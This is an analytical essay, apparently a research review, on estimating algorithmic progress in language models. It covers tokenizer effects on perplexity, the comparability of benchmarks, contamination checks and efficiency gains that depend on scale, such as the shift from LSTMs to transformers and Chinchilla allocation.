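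Model 7's 90% interval implies a standard error of about 0.54 per year around a growth rate of 1.36. By a rough calculation, if the effects of individual language models follow a bell curve, removing the 10 most influential out of 200 would shift the rate by about 1.5 standard errors. The doubling time could then lengthen from 6.1 months to about 15 or shorten to about 4. Removing about 20 could eliminate the estimated progress. If a few models have much larger effects than a bell curve allows, removing fewer would produce the same changes.

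The analysis is feasible because Ho and colleagues have released their data and code. The approximation requires a smooth formula, but model 7's regularization penalty is not smooth where a coefficient equals zero, so a researcher might have to remove the penalty or refit the formula after each deletion. The most useful output would be the list of influential models. If the list contained recording errors, correcting them would improve the estimate. If it consisted mainly of small academic models from 2022 and 2023, the eight-month figure would depend largely on how those models compare with earlier ones, and would be a weaker guide to progress in the largest training runs.

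## Are perplexities from different tokenizers and test texts comparable?

Ho and colleagues collected perplexities that had been measured with different tokenizers, test text preparation and context lengths. A model can therefore have a lower published perplexity because of how it was scored, even if it is no better. If scoring methods changed over the years, the regression may count some of the resulting change in perplexity as progress.

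### Why the token count matters

Perplexity comes from the average loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes from a text. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-word, 5,500-byte text a total loss of 3,900 nats, but their tokenizers split it differently:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity per token | 20.1 | 13.5 |
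| Perplexity per word | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Bits per byte | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Both models give the whole text the same probability, yet the second has a perplexity a third lower. Ho and colleagues attribute a 10% annual fall in perplexity to progress, so this difference would look like almost four years of better methods. The extra tokens lower the average loss per token because many are easy to predict. For instance, "berry" adds little loss after "straw" in a recipe.

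An extreme case is a script missing from a model's training text. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the tokenizer then breaks text in that script into pieces as small as single bytes, and the longer sequence lowers perplexity even though the model has not learned the language.

### Converting between measures

Let P be the perplexity per token, and let n, w and b be the numbers of tokens, words and bytes in the test text. The total loss in nats is n ln P, and the other measures divide this total by a different count:

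Perplexity per word = P^(n/w)

Bits per byte = (n/b) × log₂ P

Perplexity per word = 2^(bits per byte × b/w)

The last formula is from *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019), which justifies it by noting that a text contains the same amount of information however it is divided. The number of words or bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer. To convert a published perplexity, a researcher needs only the token count, which anyone can compute with the tokenizer and the test text.

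Small differences in token counts have large effects on perplexity per token. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tests a new way of building a tokenizer's vocabulary. On validation text, the method lowered perplexity per token by 13% but bits per character by only 1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1% cut in a loss of 5.7 nats lowers perplexity by about 5.5%. The remaining reduction, about 8%, came from splitting the text into 1.5% more tokens.

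*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) has a clearer example. It reports results for one network design trained on a collection of old books with different vocabularies. The paper gives its results in bits per token, from which the perplexities per token below follow:

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes (256 entries) | 5.93 | 1.9 | 51.6 |
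| Borrowed from LaMDA (32,000) | 1.73 | 8.7 | 42.2 |
| Borrowed from T5 (32,000) | 1.51 | 11.5 | 40.1 |
| Built from the books (32,000) | 1.47 | 12.5 | 40.9 |
| Built from the books (128,000) | 1.38 | 14.2 | 39.4 |

LaMDA and T5 are earlier Google language models. The byte-level network has the lowest perplexity per token and the highest per word. Ranking these five networks by perplexity per token would almost exactly reverse their ranking by perplexity per word.

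### What conversion leaves unsolved

Many older models have a closed vocabulary (a fixed list of words) and replace every word outside it with a single symbol. Such a model only has to predict that some unknown word comes next, while a model with an open vocabulary also has to predict the spelling, which is much harder. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (Mielke and Eisner, 2018) reports that about 3% of the words in a held-out part of WikiText-2 never occurred in the training text. A model that used subwords (word fragments) needed about 4 bits per character to predict these words, compared with 1.1 for common words.

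Replacing 3% of words with an unknown-word symbol can lower perplexity per word by roughly 40%. At 4 bits per character, an open-vocabulary model's loss on a seven-letter word is 28 bits, or 19 nats. If a closed-vocabulary model's loss on the symbol is 3 nats, its loss is 16 nats lower on each replaced word, or about 0.5 nats lower per word on average. Conversion cannot correct for this, because the two models have predicted different texts.

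One remedy is to add the loss from spelling each unknown word, as estimated by a separate character-level model, which *Latent Relation Language Models* (2019) does. Another is to score models on the original text. Mielke and Eisner do this with the raw version of WikiText-2, but reject the standard version of Penn Treebank as unfit for open-vocabulary models because its rare words have been removed.

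If every model scored on a test text used the same word list, they would all share the saving from skipping words outside it, and the regression's constants for that text would absorb most of that saving. But researchers also score newer subword models on the same benchmark. If they use the original text, progress looks slower because the newer models must spell out words that the older ones could skip. If they report perplexity per subword, progress looks faster because the loss is averaged over more tokens.

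A second complication is that a subword vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which allows four splits of the string "cab": cab, c/ab, ca/b and c/a/b. The true probability of the string is the sum over all four, but evaluations usually score only the tokenizer's default split. This makes the loss slightly too high for subword models and has no effect on models whose vocabulary allows only one split.

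The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) sampled 128 splits of each document for a transformer trained on news. Including the alternative splits lowered its perplexity by 0.3% on other news, 0.8% on Wikipedia and up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts. Chirkova and colleagues found that including them lowered the loss of the smallest GPT-2 model by 0.45% on Wikipedia and by as much as 2% on transcribed speeches. At a loss of 3 nats, a 0.45% reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 1.3%. The sum is the better measure in principle, as Cao and Rimell argue, but on Wikipedia text the correction is equivalent to less than two months of the measured progress.

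Converting to perplexity per word or per character can also fail when tokenizers alter the text. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* explains that some tokenizers merge repeated spaces or delete line breaks, so their models never have to predict them. The word count does not reflect the missing whitespace, and the character count is no longer the same for every model. The T5 vocabulary does not preserve whitespace, which may be one reason it gives the lowest perplexity per word of the 32,000-entry vocabularies. A fair comparison needs tokenizers whose output can be converted back to the exact original text.

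### Is bits per byte neutral?

Researchers often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls it tokenization-agnostic, and *Objective vs. Search* (2026) says it is directly comparable across tokenizers because the byte count depends only on the raw text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They consider an untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. On a text of n tokens and b bytes, it scores (n/b) × log₂ V bits per byte. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and the two effects do not cancel, so some untrained models score better than others. On English web text, the score is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for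 Russian.

Untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores in bits per byte because a tokenizer already reflects patterns in text. Its builders usually turn common strings into single tokens, so even a model that guesses at random among tokens gives ordinary text a higher probability than nonsense. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can simultaneously give its best score only to the true distribution, give equal scores to models with identical predictions, and give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third.

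The tokenizer is part of what a developer builds, so a better vocabulary that allows the same predictions with less compute is a real efficiency gain. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* recommends comparing only models with the same tokenizer. This is sensible for testing one change to a network, but in a study of overall progress it would leave out improvements in tokenizers.

Other corrections can give quite different answers. One proposal divides the probability of each token by how often that token occurs, and its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of this correlation came from pooling models of different sizes, since large models do better on both measures. After they subtracted the average for each size, the correlation was 0.057. To put published perplexities on a common scale, researchers should therefore use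 bits per byte or perplexity per word, and check that the underlying text is the same.

### How large are the other differences?

Ho and colleagues list several ways in which published scores differ, with examples of their size. The last column converts each example into years of progress at 10% of perplexity a year, by dividing the change in log perplexity by that of one year:

| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
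|---|---|---|
| Subwords instead of whole words, in one recurrent network | about 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Undoing the word-level preparation of WikiText-103 | about 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving the context window in larger steps | about 10% higher | 0.9 years, in reverse |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 8.27 to 5.59 | 3.7 years |

Splitting text into subwords can lower perplexity per token even if the model predicts the text no better. If perplexity is 50 per word, splitting the same text into 10% more tokens lowers perplexity per token to 35, a fall of 30%, with the total loss unchanged. Ho and colleagues expect this effect to appear as a one-time change around the first GPT models and to exaggerate progress at that point.

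How researchers prepare the test text affects perplexity because the standard WikiText files contain artefacts, such as separated punctuation, that are rare in ordinary text. A model trained on web pages predicts these artefacts badly unless researchers remove them first. Some researchers also let a model adapt to the test text during scoring, which Ho and colleagues say can have a similarly large effect.

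A transformer can read only a limited amount of text at once, so researchers score a long document by moving a window along it. The step size, or stride, affects the measured perplexity. If the window moves by its full length each time, the first tokens in each window have almost no context, so their loss is high. Moving it a few tokens at a time gives nearly every prediction a full window of context but takes far more computation. Ho and colleagues report that researchers used larger steps as models grew, to save computation, which would make newer models look slightly worse than they are.

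The Wikipedia example comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose developers changed the mix of its training text but kept the total amount fixed. Choosing better text does improve efficiency, and the regression should count that gain. But a model trained on many Wikipedia articles will do especially well on WikiText, and the gain on other text may be much smaller. A 32% improvement on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of an equally large improvement in general.

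Longer context is harder to classify as progress or artefact. Ho and colleagues used estimates of how loss falls with context length, and data on how context lengths grew, to conclude that longer contexts could account for 10% to 60% of the yearly fall in loss attributed to algorithms in the regression. Much of this is real progress, since researchers had to find more efficient ways to process long texts. But some early models might have scored better if they had been allowed more context, and the 6ND rule omits the extra operations that long contexts require. If the whole effect were an artefact and the compute slope stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from 6.1 months to between 6.8 and 15 months.

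The test text limits the gain from a longer context window. WikiText-103 articles average about 3,600 tokens, according to *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, so a much longer window mostly adds text from unrelated articles.

### When does a difference bias the rate?

A difference that affects every score on a test text equally has little effect on the estimated rate, because each text has its own constants in model 7. A difference that varies from paper to paper without any pattern adds noise, which widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. A scoring practice that becomes more or less common over time does bias the rate, because the regression attributes the resulting change in loss to release date. A practice that correlates with model size can also bias the rate indirectly, by changing the estimated compute slope. Using larger steps for larger models may be an example.

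*Block-Recurrent Transformers* argues that comparing published perplexities is meaningful only when everything else is strictly controlled, including the vocabulary, optimizer and learning rate schedule. That standard is reasonable for deciding which of two networks is better, but too strict for a regression. Averaging over many models removes differences that follow no trend, and a better optimizer or learning rate schedule is part of the progress that Ho and colleagues want to measure.

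Ho and colleagues argue that 10% a year is much more than changes in scoring could plausibly produce. This argument is persuasive for slow drift but less so for a sudden change, since a single fall of 30% equals 3.4 years of the trend and affects every later model that adopts the new practice.

The effect of a practice that lowers perplexity depends on how many models adopt it. Suppose release dates are spread evenly over six years and a practice that lowers perplexity by 30% appears halfway through. If all later models adopt it, it adds 0.09 nats a year to the apparent trend, almost as much as the whole measured rate of progress. If only one in five adopts it, it adds about 0.018 nats a year, and removing that bias would lengthen a 6.1-month doubling time to about 7.3 months. This calculation ignores growth in compute, which could make the bias larger or smaller.

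One in five may be more accurate, because most models in the dataset have the usual vocabulary size for their benchmark. But the exceptions probably include many of the large models from GPT-2 onwards, which may also have high leverage in the regression.

### The vocabulary and training-set checks

To test the effect of tokenizers, Ho and colleagues added a term to model 7 that is proportional to the logarithm of vocabulary size. With this term, the median doubling time was 5.5 months, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8 months. The new formula predicted about as well as model 7, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that tokenization doesn't substantially change their results.

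The check provides limited evidence about whether tokenizers matter. Vocabulary sizes vary greatly between the three benchmarks but little within each one, and the separate constants already absorb most differences between benchmarks. By the Frisch–Waugh result, the regression can estimate the new coefficient only from the remaining variation, which comes from a minority of models. A small change in the doubling time was therefore likely whether or not tokenizers matter. Ho and colleagues suggest the lack of variation as a reason for the result.

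A practice that hardly changed cannot have caused much bias, but the lack of variation also leaves the effect of the few unusual models uncertain. In the book experiment, each doubling of the vocabulary from 8,000 to 128,000 entries raised the loss by about 0.09 nats per token. If the same were true on WikiText-103, a model with 50,000 subwords would have a perplexity per token about 20% below that of an equally good model with the usual 268,000 words, a difference equal to about two years of measured progress.

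Vocabulary size is also an imperfect measure of how a tokenizer splits text. The LaMDA and T5 vocabularies both have 32,000 entries, but the LaMDA vocabulary produced 15% more tokens from the same books. A better check would be to convert every score to perplexity per word, using each model's actual token count, and refit the regression. If some tokenizers are no longer available, a simpler check would be to drop the models whose vocabulary is unusual for their benchmark and see how the doubling time changes.

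As the other check, Ho and colleagues classified each model by whether its training text included the benchmark's training set, its test set or both. About 85% of models had trained on the training set but not the test set, and about 2% on neither. The remaining 13% or so had trained on the test set as well, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model can memorize part of the test text, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting new text. Contamination can easily happen with WikiText because its test articles are also on Wikipedia.

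When Ho and colleagues kept only the 85%, the median doubling time was 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. If contamination had made recent models look much better than they were, removing those models should have lengthened the doubling time, but it became slightly shorter. The published coefficients for this fit imply a compute slope of 0.022, the same as before, so contaminated models do not explain why the regression's slope is so much shallower than the slope in controlled experiments.

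This is stronger evidence than the vocabulary check because it removes the suspect models altogether. But many of the removed models were probably large and recent, so the change in sample could have hidden an effect of contamination. The remaining models could also have trained on text besides the benchmark's training set, so the check does not fully isolate the effect of training data. Neither check accounts for differences in context length, stride or text preparation. Ho and colleagues tried to collect scores from roughly comparable evaluations, but papers often left out the details needed to confirm that they were comparable.

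### Do these texts represent what later models are for?

Even comparable scores would measure progress only on encyclopedia articles and newspaper text. Ho and colleagues consider this text high quality, and there was probably no better choice for a study that covers models from 2012 onward. But developers have since built models for much more varied work, such as writing code and holding conversations.

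*Byte Language Models* (2026) scores its models on a more recent and varied test set than WikiText-103. The set consists of 18,523 documents that the developers of OLMo 3, an openly published language model, used to monitor training. WikiText-103 is one of many sources, alongside books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. WikiText loss would understate developers' progress if they improved their methods and data mainly for code or conversation, and overstate it if they added more encyclopedia-like text.

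Loss is also an incomplete guide to usefulness. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of a 24-layer network, which other researchers had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte went with better task scores only weakly or not at all. The correlation between bits per byte and score was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and 0.02 for a grammar test.

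They explain this by splitting the loss on a multiple-choice answer into the loss from predicting that one of the offered answers will come next and the loss from predicting which one. Accuracy depends only on the second part, but a better prediction of the first also lowers the total loss. In 49 trained models with various tokenizers, most of the difference in bits per byte came from the first part.

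Loss and task performance improved together over a period in which compute grew a million-fold. The results from the 85 networks do not contradict this. Those networks were all of similar size and were trained on the same documents, and their task scores differed by only 1.2 to 2.4 times the ordinary variation between repeated runs, so strong correlations were unlikely. However, the regression converts a fall in loss of just 0.1 nats into a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency, and a difference that small could come from better prediction of formatting or common phrases. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text, warns that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte.

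Scoring old and new models on a broader mixture of text would help, but someone would have to rerun the old models, and for many early networks only the published score may survive. Rerunning is easier for a laboratory that has kept its own models, such as OpenAI, which has used one fixed text to compare them.

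## Do efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run?

Even if scores are perfectly comparable, a single rate of progress makes sense only if each innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The augmented scaling law assumes this because it multiplies effective parameters and effective data by factors that depend only on the release date. Under this assumption, a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP must also halve it at 10²⁴ FLOP. If some gains grow with scale, part of the measured progress comes from larger training budgets rather than new methods.

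### When a new design changes the exponent

Suppose the loss of an old design falls as C^−0.04 and the loss of a new design falls as C^−0.05:

L_old = a × C^−0.04

L_new = b × C^−0.05

To match the new design at compute C, the old design needs an amount C_old for which a × C_old^−0.04 equals b × C^−0.05. Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (a/b)^25 × C^1.25

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C_old/C = (a/b)^25 × C^0.25

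The gain grows as compute to the power of 0.25, which is one less than the ratio of the two exponents. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain about 3.2 times larger. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or about 1.4, each year, so it doubles every two years without any further innovation.

The fitted compute slope determines whether a regression counts this growth as progress. Once all developers use the new design, log loss falls by 0.05 × ln 4, or 0.069, each year. With a slope of 0.05, growth in compute explains the whole fall, so the estimated progress is zero. With the old slope of 0.04, compute explains only 0.055, and the remaining 0.014 is attributed to release date, equivalent to a gain of 1.4 times a year. A single slope fitted to both designs will usually fall between these values. This error could affect Model 7 because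 it uses the same exponents for recurrent networks and transformers, and its slope is shallower than in controlled experiments on transformers.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for efficiency gains that depend on scale. They began with ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. Their base model was a 3.6-million-parameter transformer trained on filtered web pages. For each change, they retuned the learning rate and recorded how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every variant reached.

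| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing internal values before each layer's main step, not after | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer rule for updating parameters, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09 times |
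| Newer learning rate schedules | under 1.05 times |

These gains are modest, and they overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to make a 2017-style transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern system than in the old system designed around it.

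The overlap may be smaller than this comparison implies, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while the separate gains come from individual runs. Individual runs give a combined gain of 2.7 times, much closer to 3.55.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed at most a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They left better tokenizers out of their totals because the evidence was too uncertain, and they did not test training data.

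### LSTMs and transformers at increasing scale

The main experiment compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They used 40 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

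| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

These exponents imply that the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.39. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for leading models, the advantage grows by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The difference between the two transformers is nearly independent of scale, growing as C^0.045, so compute would have to rise about five-million-fold for it to double. The choice between AdamW and plain gradient descent also had little effect on the exponent.

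At a loss of 5.3 nats, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At 4.4 nats the factor was 29, and extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The 29-fold figure also appears to rely on extending the fitted curve, because the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the fitted loss at that compute is about 4.8 nats.

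The statistical uncertainty in the exponents is at most ±0.001, but how well the LSTMs were tuned is a much larger concern. Randomly switching off parts of an LSTM during training was standard practice, but when Gundlach and colleagues stopped doing it, the loss of one model fell from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent.

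The experiment's short texts may have had the opposite effect, because every model read sequences of only 128 tokens and transformers probably gain more than LSTMs from longer ones. Overall, there is good evidence that the gap widened within the tested range, but the exponent is much less certain, and any extrapolation depends heavily on it.

### From small runs to an 11-year total

To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute used by leading models in each year. They then multiplied the transformer's gain by a calculated gain from adopting the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to data, a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, and a reduced allowance for the ablated changes.

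The first version of the paper appeared in November 2025 and a revised version in November 2026. The experimental results changed little, but the total fell by half:

| Gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM at 5.3 nats | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| Transformer over LSTM at 4.4 nats | 26 times | 29 times |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 compute (extrapolated) | 91 times | 77 times |
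| All innovations, 2012 to 2023 (extrapolated) | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |

In the first version, the total gain was 6,930-fold, and scale-dependent changes made up 89% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain, so Gundlach and colleagues concluded that only a factor of about three remained unexplained.

That comparison mixes two periods, since the 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and the 6,930-fold gain covers eleven. Over eleven years, the regression's doubling time of 7.5 months gives a gain of about 200,000 times. Comparing doubling times is fairer, and the experiments' total implies 10.3 months in the first version and 11.3 months in the revised one. The experiments therefore account for most of the regression's rate. The remainder is still substantial and could come from better training data, longer context, other omitted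 innovations or errors in either estimate.

The total is also very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or doubling times of about 15 and 9 months. When they changed the exponents without adjusting the other constants, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The narrower range is more informative, because the wider one includes curves that contradict the experiments. But nobody has checked that the LSTM's exponent stays the same over the eight orders of magnitude between the largest experimental runs, which used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and frontier models, whose budgets Ho and colleagues put at 10²⁵.

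### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at all scales, while compute-dependent ones give small gains or losses in small training runs but large gains in big ones. The researchers sorted well-known innovations by reviewing published results, then tested several in nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes.

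The compute-independent innovations together gave an efficiency gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. These results fit the proposed division, but two model sizes are too few to estimate an exponent, and the compute-dependent innovations have not yet shown a large gain.

The evidence on compute-dependent innovations is especially thin. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* claims that the largest historical advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that the researchers' experiments covered only one such innovation. That innovation, multi-query attention, mainly saves memory. The broader claim therefore rests on the literature review.

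Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's efficiency gain at 20 to 50 times, using results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. On English-to-German translation (which they mislabel as English-to-French), the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier system, a factor of 23. On English-to-French, the larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a factor of 52. Both comparisons overstate the gain because they set the transformer against an ensemble, which combines several separately trained models and so uses several times the compute of one.

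### How large a gain does the regression give the transformer?

Gundlach and colleagues contrast their small-scale results with a 60-fold gain from LSTMs to transformers, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. They misread Ho and colleagues, who quote a 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found by comparing a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation.

Ho and colleagues estimate that another design would need 9.6 times as much compute to match a transformer, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. They added a term to model 7 that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The fitted reduction was 5.4%, and they calculated how much more compute would achieve the same reduction in another design.

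With the correct figure, the disagreement changes direction. The regression's estimate is close to the 7.9-fold gain in the small experiments but far below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2017 compute. The translation results also suggest a larger gain than the regression does. One likely reason for the regression's lower estimate is that transformers are newer than most of the other models in the dataset, so the regression can attribute part of their advantage to release date.

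The added term can't show whether the gain depends on scale, because it is defined to lower loss by the same percentage for small and large models. Ho and colleagues report a gain of 8.4 times at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 times at 10²⁵, but these figures are similar because of the formula. The conversion from loss to compute also depends on the slope. A 5.4% reduction in loss equals about nine times the compute at a slope of 0.025, but only three times at a slope of 0.05.

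The fit without transformers has an interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months, which is too wide to show whether methods were improving steadily among the older designs.

Ho and colleagues found that the estimated rate did not fall after 2018, but this is also less informative than it seems. If the transformer's advantage kept growing as training budgets rose, the estimated rate could have stayed high even with little further innovation.

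### Letting the exponents change

Ho and colleagues also tried three structures in which the exponents could differ. Model 13 has separate exponents for transformers and for other designs. In model 14, the exponents change with the release date, and the model includes no other form of progress. Model 15 combines these changing exponents with the usual year coefficients.

| Structure | Lowest mean squared error |
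|---|---|
| No date terms, shared exponents (model 16) | 0.0629 |
| No date terms, separate exponents for transformers (model 17) | 0.0567 |
| Exponents that change with date (model 14) | 0.0514 |
| Model 7 | 0.0468 |
| Year coefficients and changing exponents (model 15) | 0.0461 |
| Year coefficients and separate exponents for transformers (model 13) | 0.0438 |

According to the main text of the paper, model 7 outperforms models 13 to 15 in cross-validation, but model 13 has lower published errors than model 7 at all six regularization strengths. The claim appears in the same words in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, so it may be left over from before the data review.

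Giving transformers their own exponents, without date terms, achieves almost 40% of the improvement that model 7 gains by including dates. Some of the apparent steady progress could therefore be a difference between transformers and other models. This is only suggestive, because separate exponents also let the formula capture a constant advantage for transformers. Adding year coefficients still improves the predictions a good deal, so a difference in exponents doesn't explain all of the change over time.

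Ho and colleagues consider progress through changing exponents negligible, partly because model 14 predicted about as well as formulas that assume no progress. This holds whenever the fit includes regularization, with errors of about 0.064. Without regularization, model 14's error falls to 0.0514, a drop equal to about 70% of the improvement from adding dates.

The form of the formula may explain the difference. In models 14 and 15, the exponents change in proportion to the logarithm of Y, which the paper defines as the year. If Y is the calendar year, its logarithm rises by only 0.0054 between 2012 and 2023. Raising an exponent by 0.01 over that period would require a coefficient of about 1.8, and regularization discourages coefficients that large. The fitted coefficients of 0.001 to 0.01 would leave the exponents almost unchanged. Measuring time in years since 2012 would have made the test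 fairer. These results are weak evidence against scale-dependent progress.

### How much did Chinchilla allocation save?

Developers can also get an efficiency gain that depends on scale by changing how they divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so the efficiency lost by following the earlier advice increases with the compute budget.

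The 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues estimated the saving from this correction at two to four times for the largest models at the time. In the later version, they reduced the estimate to 1.25 times at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 times at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that gives much larger savings for large training runs. The saving is almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3 times at 10²², and about 18 times at 10²⁴.

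Part of this gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. With the corrected constants, the saving at 10²⁴ FLOP falls from about 18-fold to about 8-fold.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Under the Kaplan formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model with PaLM's compute budget would have more than two trillion parameters and less than 0.1 training tokens per parameter, whereas PaLM's developers used 1.44 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla ratio would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 10 relative to the formula, but only 1.7 relative to what the developers did. The second comparison is the relevant one for a study of published models, and it agrees well with the revised estimate from Ho and colleagues. The extrapolated total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic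 Progress in AI* probably overstates the gain from switching to the Chinchilla ratio.

### Is the eight-month figure an artifact?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes from the first version of the experiments that the eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of the regression method. The post gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs. If the transformer's advantage were ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, the regression would show an additional tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

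Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The post treats better data and methods for handling long texts separately from these improvements. Byrnes describes it as a quick piece by someone who is "not remotely an expert", and its case against the regression relies entirely on Gundlach and colleagues.

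It is fair to call the growing gain an "artifact" if the question is how fast researchers invent better methods, but the gain does reduce the compute needed to train at larger scales. If the extrapolation is right, a developer who had only LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a large transformer. The regression measures effective compute at the scales developers chose, so it should include this reduction. But it would be wrong to assume that the same rate would have continued with fixed budgets, or that it applies equally to small models.

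The regression also doesn't behave exactly as the post describes. It would show the full additional tenfold gain only if its fitted slope matched the LSTM's, and would show none of it if the slope matched the transformer's. Model 7's shallow slope makes a large distortion plausible, but nobody has measured it by simulating such a scenario and fitting model 7 to the results.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's estimates to calculate how much of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 could depend on growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so a measurement at that scale starting after the switch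 would show much slower progress.

These figures could change if other innovations also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 times at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of at most two. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, says that comparisons understate the gain if they don't adjust for the very different numbers of tokens per active parameter that mixture-of-experts and ordinary models need. Other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering training data helps in small runs but can hurt in very large ones.

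### Choosing the reference point

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the rate of progress depends entirely on the reference design. They consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, with no change in method. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A rate of progress therefore needs a stated reference design as well as dates and an amount of compute.

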